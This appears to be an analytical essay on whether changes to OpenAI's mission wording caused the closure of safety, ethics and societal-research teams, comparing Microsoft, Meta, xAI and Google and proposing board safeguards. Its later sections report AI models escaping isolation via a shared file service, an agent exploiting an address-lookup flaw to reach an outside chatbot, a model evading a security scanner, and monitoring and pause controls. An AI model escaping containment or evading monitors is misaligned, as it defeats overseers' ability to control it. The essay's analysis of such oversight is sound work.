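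Staff who check for bias or privacy problems are also short of time. Companies prefer to assign engineers to building models, and the checks often have to fit into schedules and budgets that product teams set. The staff end up running superficial tests even though they know how to run better ones. Some of their colleagues avoid the work altogether and choose projects with more support.

Deng and colleagues also found progress. Earlier studies mostly describe individuals who improvised, while studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs and regular testing procedures. At some companies, good documentation counts toward an employee's performance targets, which makes it more likely to lead to a promotion. But staff in several studies feared that such work was turning into box-ticking.

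For a smaller study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The ethics staff's coworkers were usually friendly and agreed that ethics mattered, but product launches took priority. Ethics was also hard to measure in companies that rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on.

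One interviewee, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice president would defend a team that was getting in the way of a launch. Another had interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. To justify slowing the product down, his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, and he never saw anyone find evidence that strong. This is the reversed burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues suspect at AI labs. The interview is better evidence of it than they had, but it covers only one team.

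The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what the team had already tried. OpenAI's safety staff have had a similar experience over a longer period. Since 2024, several teams have closed and safety systems has had three heads.

Some staff got colleagues to listen by relabeling their work. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and told product teams that she was there to help them make something better. This approach is sensible, and the claim is often true, but it only works for harms that also make the product worse. A chatbot that flatters lonely people until they can't stop talking to it may look excellent by the usual product measures.

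People who insisted on raising problems risked their careers. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to find a problem just before or after a launch and have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but anyone who can talk to a lab's product managers could ask the same question.

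Testers can have even less status. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) or closely related work. Testing often started after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release. By then, a serious problem is expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted that they should let the defending team win. When another team paused the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system, their furious leaders ordered them to stop the attacks.

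The testers were often junior as well. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that her company would try to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because that would be enough to avoid regulators' attention.

Labs like OpenAI differ from these workplaces. The testers in China were 26 on average, more than half had less than a year's experience, and five worked at universities. A leading lab's evaluators are usually more senior, and some can point to a published framework. The people in the other two studies mostly worked on fairness and similar topics at many kinds of companies, some with hundreds of thousands of employees. Their experience is a good guide to the position of product safety and societal research staff, but a poorer one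 for alignment researchers, who can often show that they have improved the model.

The interviews may also be biased, because people who feel ignored have more reason to talk to a researcher. However, Ali and colleagues approached over 150 people, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the worst stories could be missing. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, and only two ran controlled experiments. Together, these studies show that low status is common, but not that a narrower mission causes it.

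### What labs publish about

A lab's published papers show which subjects it has supported for long enough to produce results. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways for models to learn from human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and nine were about testing for dangerous capabilities.

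Only one paper was about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise flawed to test safety methods. None was about controlling a model that its developers don't trust. Both subjects are close to the search for hidden goals, the part of alignment research that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests a lab would neglect. Learning from human feedback, by contrast, makes a chatbot more useful to paying customers.

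Delaney and colleagues didn't expect labs to become much more interested in model organisms. That now looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic has since published several model organism studies. So commercial value influences what labs study but doesn't fully determine it.

The map covers only technical research on building safe models. It leaves out governance, the wider effects of AI and any work the labs kept private, so it can't show whether societal research has shrunk relative to alignment research.

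In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly. They collected papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Then they searched titles and abstracts for words associated with risks of AI in actual use. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers mentioned any of these risks.

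The subjects differ in ways that the overall figures don't show. The table shows six of the eight subjects that Strauss and colleagues searched for, with each count as a share of all 3,578 university papers or all 1,527 company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Medical uses | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
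| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. Customers complain when a chatbot invents a court case, but the people a propaganda campaign deceives are usually not the company's customers. Both groups neglected persuasion and flattery, giving them about the same tiny share of their papers. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on the risk that people become addicted to AI or form relationships with it.

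Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% at the universities. But the companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and left most of the research on ethics and bias to academics.

These numbers are rough. The search terms for persuasion and flattery didn't include "manipulation", for instance, so the search could have missed relevant papers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for only 126 of the 1,527 company papers, while Google DeepMind accounts for 969. The figures are therefore of little use for judging OpenAI, and readers can't tell from a total for the whole period what changed after OpenAI adopted "AGI focus" in 2023.

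The January 2026 count that sorts labs' research by title tracks individual labs over time. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share of the research was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, the opposite of what the companies' reputations would suggest.

Readers correctly pointed out that the count missed many Anthropic posts that appear only on the company's separate alignment site. They also noted that the count included Google DeepMind's work in other sciences, which makes safety look like a smaller part of that lab's research on language models.

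The most serious objection is that labs don't publish most of their research on making frontier models more capable. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety papers and 20 others one year. If it does the same mix of research the next year but withholds ten of the other papers, safety's share of its publications rises from 50% to 67%.

### Limits on publishing

Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They think the lab may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, and that its new responsibility for Google's Gemini models probably also contributed to the drop.

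Secrecy can be good for safety. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on a model's defenses could help people defeat them, and that some safety research also helps competitors or foreign governments build more capable models. But these reasons apply mainly to alignment research and evaluation. A study of unemployment probably couldn't help anyone build a weapon, so a lab that withholds such a study is more likely to be worried about its reputation or its lobbying.

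Two departures from OpenAI suggest this is a real problem for societal researchers. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI's publishing constraints had become too much for him, although he thought some constraints were reasonable in industry. He also wanted to be more independent.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025. Wired reported that his parting message described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. Both men studied AI's effects on society, and they complained more about independence than money, so a check of budgets and headcounts would have missed their complaints. Two people's accounts can't establish how the company treats everyone else.

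### How persuasion lost its place in release decisions

Until April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treated persuasion as one of the risks to assess before releasing a model. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company then dropped these assessments. It would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying through its terms of service, and monitor how people used the models after release.

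OpenAI still treated manipulation as its responsibility, but the work now fell more to product safety staff than to evaluators and was no longer tied to release decisions. Under the framework, an evaluator who found before launch that a model was dangerously persuasive could have argued for holding it back. After launch, staff who find a propaganda campaign can ban the accounts, but the election may already be over.

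An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the change was reasonable. Persuasion is hard to test before release, and it is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical attack. It can also do good, as researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot was effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories.

Critics thought the timing was poor. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen, who studies AI governance, worried that companies would stop prioritizing risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

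Persuasion is hard to measure, as the researcher says, but that isn't a good reason to stop trying. With a rough test before release, OpenAI could still have learned whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last one, and it could also have monitored how the model was used. Instead, OpenAI removed the risk that was hardest to measure from the framework, as the theory of measurable tasks predicts.

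Around the same time as OpenAI's change, drafters of the European Union's code of practice for AI models were making tests for disinformation voluntary, according to some members of the European Parliament. The new British and American remits for AI testing also prioritized weapons and cyberattacks over effects on society. OpenAI may have been following a wider change in what people counted as a catastrophic risk.

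Some experts praised OpenAI's 2025 update for its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so an evaluator's power to delay a launch could depend partly on what another company does.

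### Whether policy and societal research lost most

"AGI focus" left alignment research and evaluation in scope but made it unclear whether societal research still counted, so societal research should have lost more than the other two. OpenAI's record since then mostly fits that expectation. Evaluators lost the persuasion tests and perhaps their own team, but their results can still trigger costly safeguards. Alignment researchers lost the Superalignment team, but outside assessors now check the models, and the company wants safety documentation before training continues.

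Societal researchers have no comparable authority. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, and the leaders of both have left the company. No public threshold for unemployment or loneliness requires OpenAI to act. But societal researchers never had much authority. In 2022, a labor economist couldn't delay a launch by predicting layoffs either, so part of the gap between societal research and evaluation predates the change in wording.

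OpenAI still does a lot of policy work. The public policy agenda it published in June 2026 has sections on young people's safety, education, workers and deepfakes. But the agenda comes from the company's global affairs department and sets out priorities for public policy, which is a different job from finding out how AI affects people. A researcher studying unemployment has to report it if the company's own product is causing job losses, while an advocate working on the same issue does not.

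The number of staff with "policy" in their job titles could therefore grow while independent research shrinks. It would be more informative to check whether OpenAI has published a study by its own economists or social scientists whose conclusion makes the company's case to governments harder to argue.

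## Judging whether the wording caused the change

After OpenAI adopted "AGI focus", it closed two teams that worked on policy and AI's effects on society. The closures roughly fit the idea that the wording caused them, but companies often close teams, and some that never wrote a scope rule have also broken up their AI ethics teams. Four tests help separate the effect of the wording from everything else going on at a lab.

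- Timing: did the wording change before the safety work lost ground?
- Pattern: did work outside the new scope lose more than work inside it? A general squeeze would hurt both.
- Documents: did anyone cite the rule when they cut or refused work?
- Comparison: did labs without such a rule do the same thing?

Federal gun research shows how these tests work when the records are good. The timing of the change in research fits the Dickey Amendment as the cause, but the NIH reacted less strongly to the same wording, which suggests that the threat to the CDC's budget mattered more than the text. People outside an AI lab don't have comparable records about the lab.

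### Putting the dates in order

OpenAI's "AGI focus" value appeared between September 25 and October 12, 2023. About seven months later, on May 17, 2024, the company confirmed that it had dissolved the Superalignment team. The board crisis began between these events, on November 17, 2023.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began, but none dated it to October. If a scope rule had changed budgets that month, they would probably have remembered it.

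The AGI Readiness team closed on October 23, 2024, a year after the new values appeared. A year's delay is plausible, because budgets and hiring plans take time to change, but many other things could have caused the closure in that time. One possible cause is the $6.6 billion investment that OpenAI announced three weeks before the closure, which brought pressure to restructure.

Fidji Simo's order to avoid "side quests" did not cause OpenAI to close its Mission Alignment team, because the closure came first. Platformer reported the closure on February 11, 2026, and Simo gave the order to staff in the week of March 9. The "code red" memo did come before the reported closure, by about ten weeks, and so did the signing of the tax form without "safely", by about twelve.

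Executives often settle on a new focus some time before they announce it, so a single plan could still have led to both the closure of Mission Alignment and Simo's speech. In that case, the speech would not have caused the closure. Someone with OpenAI's planning documents from January 2026 could check this.

The breakup of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes, came at the end of July 2026, about twenty weeks after the order against side quests but only about four weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

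These dates are weak evidence that the wording changes caused the closures, because OpenAI has changed its wording so often. Between October 12, 2023, and July 31, 2026, about half of all days fell within eight months after one of its narrowings. Three of the four closures, counting Preparedness, fell on such days. If the closures had happened at random, at least three of the four would have done so about 31% of the time. This calculation is crude, since four closures are very few and the eight-month window is arbitrary.

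### Whether the losses followed the scope

Superalignment was the first team to close, even though its work was clearly within the scope of "AGI focus." If that wording had determined which teams were kept, Superalignment should have been among the least likely to close.

The AGI Readiness team fits the rule better, because it did the policy and societal research that the wording had put in doubt. But the team could have argued that preparing the world for AGI helps make AGI beneficial, and its name included "AGI".

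The closure of the Mission Alignment team hardly fits the idea that the new wording led to it. The team's job was to promote the sentence that the edited tax form adopted, so the edit formally strengthened the team's position shortly before it closed.

Commercial pressure would produce much the same pattern as the scope rule, because societal research brings in no revenue. The number of societal researchers who left therefore can't show which one was responsible. Work that the two would affect differently is more useful evidence. The scope rule would favor long-term alignment research, which was in scope but earned little, while commercial pressure would favor shopping inside ChatGPT, which could earn money but is hard to describe as a step toward AGI.

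In the two years after OpenAI adopted "AGI focus", it closed Superalignment and launched shopping features. Both decisions fit the commercial explanation but not the rule. (The Sora video generator is less clear, since OpenAI argued in 2024 that video models could become simulators of the physical world.) Two decisions can't settle the matter, but they suggest that managers didn't apply the rule strictly to products, and so perhaps not to safety work either.

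### Who cited the rule

No public memo, email or budget decision shows an OpenAI manager refusing safety work because it was "out of scope". The people with the most reason to cite the rule against the company have also blamed other things. According to TNW, Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of building shiny products. In court, Rosie Campbell described a shift from research to commercial products. Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham objected mainly to limits on their independence.

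This silence about the wording is only moderate evidence that it didn't cause the change. Managers rarely write down why they refuse a request, and someone who says that a study "isn't a priority" may be thinking of the narrower mission. Until mid-2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also discouraged former staff from talking.

The order against side quests is even harder to trace through documents, because reporters disagree about who gave it and what it told staff to focus on. TNW says Altman wanted staff to concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, while The Decoder says Simo wanted them to focus on coding tools and business customers. OpenAI described the changes to Preparedness as streamlining. TNW comments that the restructuring answered whether safety counts as a side quest "by implication, rather than in words", but that is an interpretation and would fail the document test.

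Even a memo that quoted the rule wouldn't be conclusive, because a manager who wants to close a team for other reasons may cite the rule as a more polite explanation. The most convincing document would come from a manager who wanted to approve a project but felt that the rule prevented it.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft broke up an AI ethics team before OpenAI wrote "AGI focus". Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven.

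In a recording of a meeting about the 2022 reorganization, a Microsoft vice president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. He gave speed as the reason for the reorganization and didn't say that ethics was outside Microsoft's mission. Microsoft was also laying off 10,000 people at the time. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had added responsible AI staff elsewhere.

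In a similar case, The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team, moving most of the members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI, which could be true if the members continued that work in their new teams. Meta had no equivalent of "AGI focus", but Zuckerberg had declared 2023 a "year of efficiency" and promised to cancel lower-priority projects, which an employee might have found hard to distinguish from a narrower mission.

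Two of OpenAI's main competitors or partners broke up ethics teams within eight months of each other, and neither had written a scope rule for AI. This makes it more likely that OpenAI would have closed some of its teams regardless of how its mission was worded.

xAI never had much safety work to lose. Olson counted two or three people working on it full-time, and CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of the company's small safety team had recently announced they were leaving. xAI's mission had no safety qualifier from the start, so removing one can't have caused the departures. The case could still support the weaker claim that companies whose missions mention safety employ more safety staff. But Musk chose both the mission and the staffing, so his priorities explain the match between them at least as well.

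### Google's moves in both directions

In January 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent employees a list of priorities for the year with responsible AI at the top. That same month, the small team that reviewed Google's projects for ethical problems lost its leader and Google began restructuring it, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. This is nearly the reverse of a narrowing, because Google's wording put more emphasis on responsible AI while the company was restructuring the team.

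Three months later, Google moved its research division's responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind. It explained in *Building for our AI future* that the teams would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". OpenAI made almost the same argument when it put its safety teams under research in 2026.

Google then moved people the other way. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported on August 28 that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to the global affairs organization in early September. Some staff worried that they would become less independent and less able to find risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access.

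If those fears come true, evaluation will suffer as well as societal research. Evaluators need access to unreleased models, which is easier to get from colleagues than from another department. The team is also now closer to Google's lobbyists, who have an interest in what it publishes. Still, Google moved the team rather than closing it, and could give it full access in its new department.

Competition is the obvious explanation for the wider reorganization. Pichai announced it on August 5 in a memo that stressed acceleration and focus on the AI frontier (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to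 California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) mentions delays and the loss of talented staff.

Changes in leadership can also affect safety work. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab and that power was shifting from London to California. A responsibility team that depended on DeepMind's independence would have lost protection however the mission was worded.

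Google is therefore an imperfect example of a lab that didn't narrow its mission. The August memo came about a month before the team's transfer, so it passes the timing test more easily than "AGI focus" does for any of OpenAI's closures. But nobody has reported that managers cited the memo when they moved the team. DeepMind's stated aim of building AI responsibly also didn't prevent the move.

### Other explanations for OpenAI's closures

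Leadership conflict explains the end of Superalignment better than the wording does. The team lost its most influential defender in the board crisis, and most of Kahn's sources thought the team's access to computing power got worse afterward. Conflict does less to explain what happened in 2026, long after Sutskever and Leike had left.

OpenAI has had strong competitors for years, so competition can explain constant pressure on its safety teams but not why one closed in a particular month. Competition is a more convincing explanation after a specific event, such as the advances by rivals that led to the code red.

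Growth also explains some of the turnover. A company that keeps adding staff and products will reorganize often, and safety teams will sometimes disappear along with others. If growth is the main cause, departments unrelated to safety should be just as unsettled, and they have been. TNW cites a count of twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, including its chief revenue officer, and a report that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

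Preparation for a share listing can explain the later changes, but it explains the 2024 changes poorly. TNW reports that OpenAI was streamlining ahead of an expected listing, when its revenue had passed $40 billion a year and business customers were bringing in more of it than ChatGPT. A company in that position wants to look efficient, which fits the order against side quests and the breakup of Preparedness.

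Commercial funding was present for more of the period than the listing was, and it may also have had its effect by shaping how people understood the wording. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, discuss leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. They argue that a company's definition of AGI affects what it prioritizes and which problems it can defer. A manager who thinks of AGI as a very profitable product would read "AGI focus" as an instruction to make money. There is no evidence that managers read the value that way, and the two companies wrote the profit threshold for a contract. But OpenAI's Charter defines AGI partly by its ability to do "economically valuable work", so the reading isn't absurd.

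Finding another cause doesn't always rule out the wording as a cause. Suppose investors want a lab to cut its societal research. If managers would have made the cut under any mission, the new wording made no difference. If they overcame their colleagues' objections only because they could cite the new wording, it helped cause the cut, even though the pressure began with the investors.

One way to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the pressure is to look at what happens when the wording is removed but the pressure remains. By March 20, 2026, OpenAI had dropped the "out of scope" clause from its careers page, and in April it published principles that gave societal research more room. That summer the head of ethics and the chief futurist both left, and OpenAI rearranged the work of the Preparedness team. Evidently the company didn't need the clause to make such changes. The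 comparison is imperfect because staff had already heard the order against side quests, and a few months is too short to rebuild a research team.

The wording is more likely to have made a difference with AGI Readiness than in the other cases, because the rule came first, it cast doubt on the team's kind of work, and a manager could have used it to win an argument. But nobody has shown that a manager did so, and the new investment is a good alternative explanation.

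### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and held back a finished model. These decisions are evidence against the view that narrower wording has left its safety staff powerless.

The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains how the models got out. They were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they wrote files to an internal software distribution service and used it as a message board. They reached the internet through the same service.

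On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking skills as reasons for slowing down. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources toward safety.

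The order in which OpenAI restarted its research is better evidence of its priorities than the pause itself. It had to move its research into more secure environments, and many projects had to wait. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that safety and alignment work got priority. Outsiders rarely see a lab choose between safety research and other research when both need the same scarce resource.

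The new monitoring rules also gave safety staff more authority. Under the procedures Fortune (2026) describes, an automated system alerts the safety, security and research teams to worrying behavior, and they must pause the training run unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Barkett and colleagues had worried that people who want to wait must prove that something is dangerous, but this rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

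eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed during development. That would be a sixth of the new total, compared with the 1% to 2% that the Superalignment team reportedly received. But the comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because watching today's models doesn't replace research on how to align much smarter ones.

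The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1. An agent in training had used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to other misbehavior and reports that it was the second in three months.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors noticed the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. This suggests staff didn't meet the 30-minute limit, if it already applied to that job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is an improvement, but it doesn't make the decision faster, and it isn't clear how much of the two and a half hours staff spent deciding.

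OpenAI later tested the new barriers by having its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. On October 23, OpenAI published these findings in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, along with an account of how training had resumed. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish these weaknesses if it only wanted to look safe.

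### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, in the middle of the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) treats this as a decision not to release the model, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today, calls it a delay.

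Either way, the decision is good evidence that safety work had status within OpenAI. The concerns came from the company's own researchers, and it let its head of safety explain them in public. The timing was also inconvenient, because Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day and could presumably have presented a new model there.

However, AI executives were also due to meet President Trump that day, so OpenAI had a reason to look careful. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had already asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve customers one by one. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also mentions resignations, public warnings from former researchers and a shortage of computing power so severe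 that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. When chips are that scarce, a company gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers.

A less famous pause is harder to attribute to public pressure because OpenAI had no public scandal to respond to. The company describes an earlier model that worked around a security scanner and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI stopped its staff from using the model and rebuilt the safeguards. However, halting internal use is a much smaller sacrifice than canceling a launch.

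TNW suggested in August that the real test would be whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. The result is mixed. OpenAI seems to have disclosed the September pause itself, but the Wall Street Journal was the first to report that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the pauses say about the wording

The pauses fit the narrower claim that work named in a mission does well. They gave more authority to evaluators, alignment researchers and security staff, whose work every version of OpenAI's wording had kept in scope, but did nothing obvious for people who study unemployment or loneliness. OpenAI's policy staff also remain busy, but the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, is about defending against hackers and offers little to societal researchers whose subjects are unrelated to the July incident.

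OpenAI justified the pauses by citing the incident and the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, not its mission. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches that threshold. A threshold that triggers required safeguards is much easier to act on than a phrase like "safely benefits humanity". It also passes the document test, which "AGI focus" fails, because OpenAI named the threshold when it slowed down.

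*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November paper, extends this approach. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and an internal Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree.

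OpenAI's executives still make the final decisions on safeguards, at least under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. They can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company concedes that it will be hard to make its proposed safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behavior.

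The pauses may show earlier neglect. If OpenAI had given containment and alignment more resources in 2024 and 2025, its models might never have reached Hugging Face. But other labs had similar trouble. eWeek notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models got into real organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's mission still referred to responsible development, so such wording evidently doesn't prevent these incidents.

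The wording also doesn't predict which lab will be more cautious afterward. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, while Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behavior that might have made a pause necessary. Both labs were slowing some releases but not stopping. OpenAI, which had deleted "safely" from its mission, went further than Anthropic, which had kept "responsible", though OpenAI may also have had more to fix.

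The table applies the tests to each episode. "Unknown" means that no public evidence answers the question.

| Episode and possible cause in the wording | Timing | Pattern | Documents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment closes, May 2024; "AGI focus" | Wording came first by seven months, with the board crisis in between | Doesn't fit, since the work was in scope | No known citation of the rule | Microsoft and Meta broke up ethics teams without such a rule; no close match for alignment research |
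| AGI Readiness closes, October 2024; "AGI focus" | Wording came first by a year | Fits, but commercial pressure fits too | No known citation of the rule | Microsoft and Meta cut broadly similar work |
| Mission Alignment closes, by February 11, 2026; "code red" | Memo came first by ten weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mission Alignment closes, by February 11, 2026; "side quests" | Fails, since the order came four weeks later | Can't rescue a failed timing test | Unknown | Unknown |
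| Preparedness work split up, July 2026 (OpenAI denies disbanding the team); "side quests" | Order came first by twenty weeks | Weak fit, since evaluations could still slow a model | OpenAI cited streamlining | Google moved its responsibility team weeks later |
| Training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra held back, August to October 2026; April principles | Wording came first | Alignment and evaluation gained; effect on societal research unknown | OpenAI cited incidents and its Preparedness Framework | Anthropic slowed some releases but announced no similar pause |
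| Microsoft's ethics and society team, March 2023; no scope rule | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | An executive cited pressure for speed | Happened before "AGI focus" existed |
| Meta's Responsible AI team, November 2023; "year of efficiency" | Slogan came first by months | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft had made a similar cut in March |
| xAI safety staff leave, around January 2026; no narrowing | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Unknown | Safety work was small from the start |
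| Google's 90-person team leaves DeepMind, September 2026; August 5 memo | Memo came first by about a month | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI had moved its safety teams closer to research in July |

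## Protecting safety work when a mission is narrowed

A board can protect safety work at its own lab without knowing whether the wording of OpenAI's mission caused its team closures, because most of the available protections also guard against commercial pressure or an unsympathetic new chief executive. The board may want the focus that Rotemberg and Saloner recommend for innovative companies without losing any of the four kinds of safety work.

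### Name the work in the scope rule

The cheapest protection is a better sentence. OpenAI's 2023 value committed the company to "safe, beneficial AGI" and then put anything that didn't help with that out of scope. A lab could keep the exclusion and add to it:

> Anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope. Four kinds of work always help: research on making models do what people intend, tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of the people who use our products today, and research on how AI affects society, whatever it finds.

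| Team | Original clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers looking for hidden goals | In, because AGI has to be safe | In by name |
| Evaluators testing for help with pathogens | Probably in | In by name |
| Product safety staff who protect teenagers | Depends on another value | In by name |
| Economists studying job losses | Arguable | In by name |
| Lobbyists for the lab's policy positions | Arguable | Still arguable, since lobbying isn't research |
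| Engineers adding shopping to a chatbot | Out, if managers read it strictly | Still out |

The economist no longer has to win an argument about what "that" means, and managers can still turn down the shopping feature. The words "whatever it finds" are there because a good study of job losses may embarrass the lab.

But the clause only allows a safety team to exist and doesn't fund it. Managers who want to withhold funding will answer requests with "not this quarter" instead of "out of scope", so the board should ask for a list of refused requests with the reasons. Teams that build more capable models may also start calling their work alignment research.

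Someone can also delete the clause, just as OpenAI quietly replaced its values in 2023. OpenAI's mission is now much harder to change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so its restructuring could proceed, requires the company to get the foundation's written approval before amending the mission in its corporate charter. The foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees. A board that wants to protect the four kinds of work should therefore name them in the document that is hardest to edit, and can repeat them on the careers page.

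The same agreement requires OpenAI to publish its 2018 Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter's promises on safety research are therefore still official, even though Altman's principles of April 2026 don't mention them.

### Reserve a share of current resources

The compute OpenAI pledged to safety, set at 20%, became a smaller share of the company's total as the company grew. A board can avoid this by reserving a percentage of the compute the lab uses each quarter for its safety teams and publishing how much they received. Their allocation then grows with the lab without anyone having to request an increase.

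In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. They think this would cost relatively little. Anthropic currently makes one official responsible for ensuring its safety policy gets "sufficient resources", but outsiders can't check whether the resources are sufficient.

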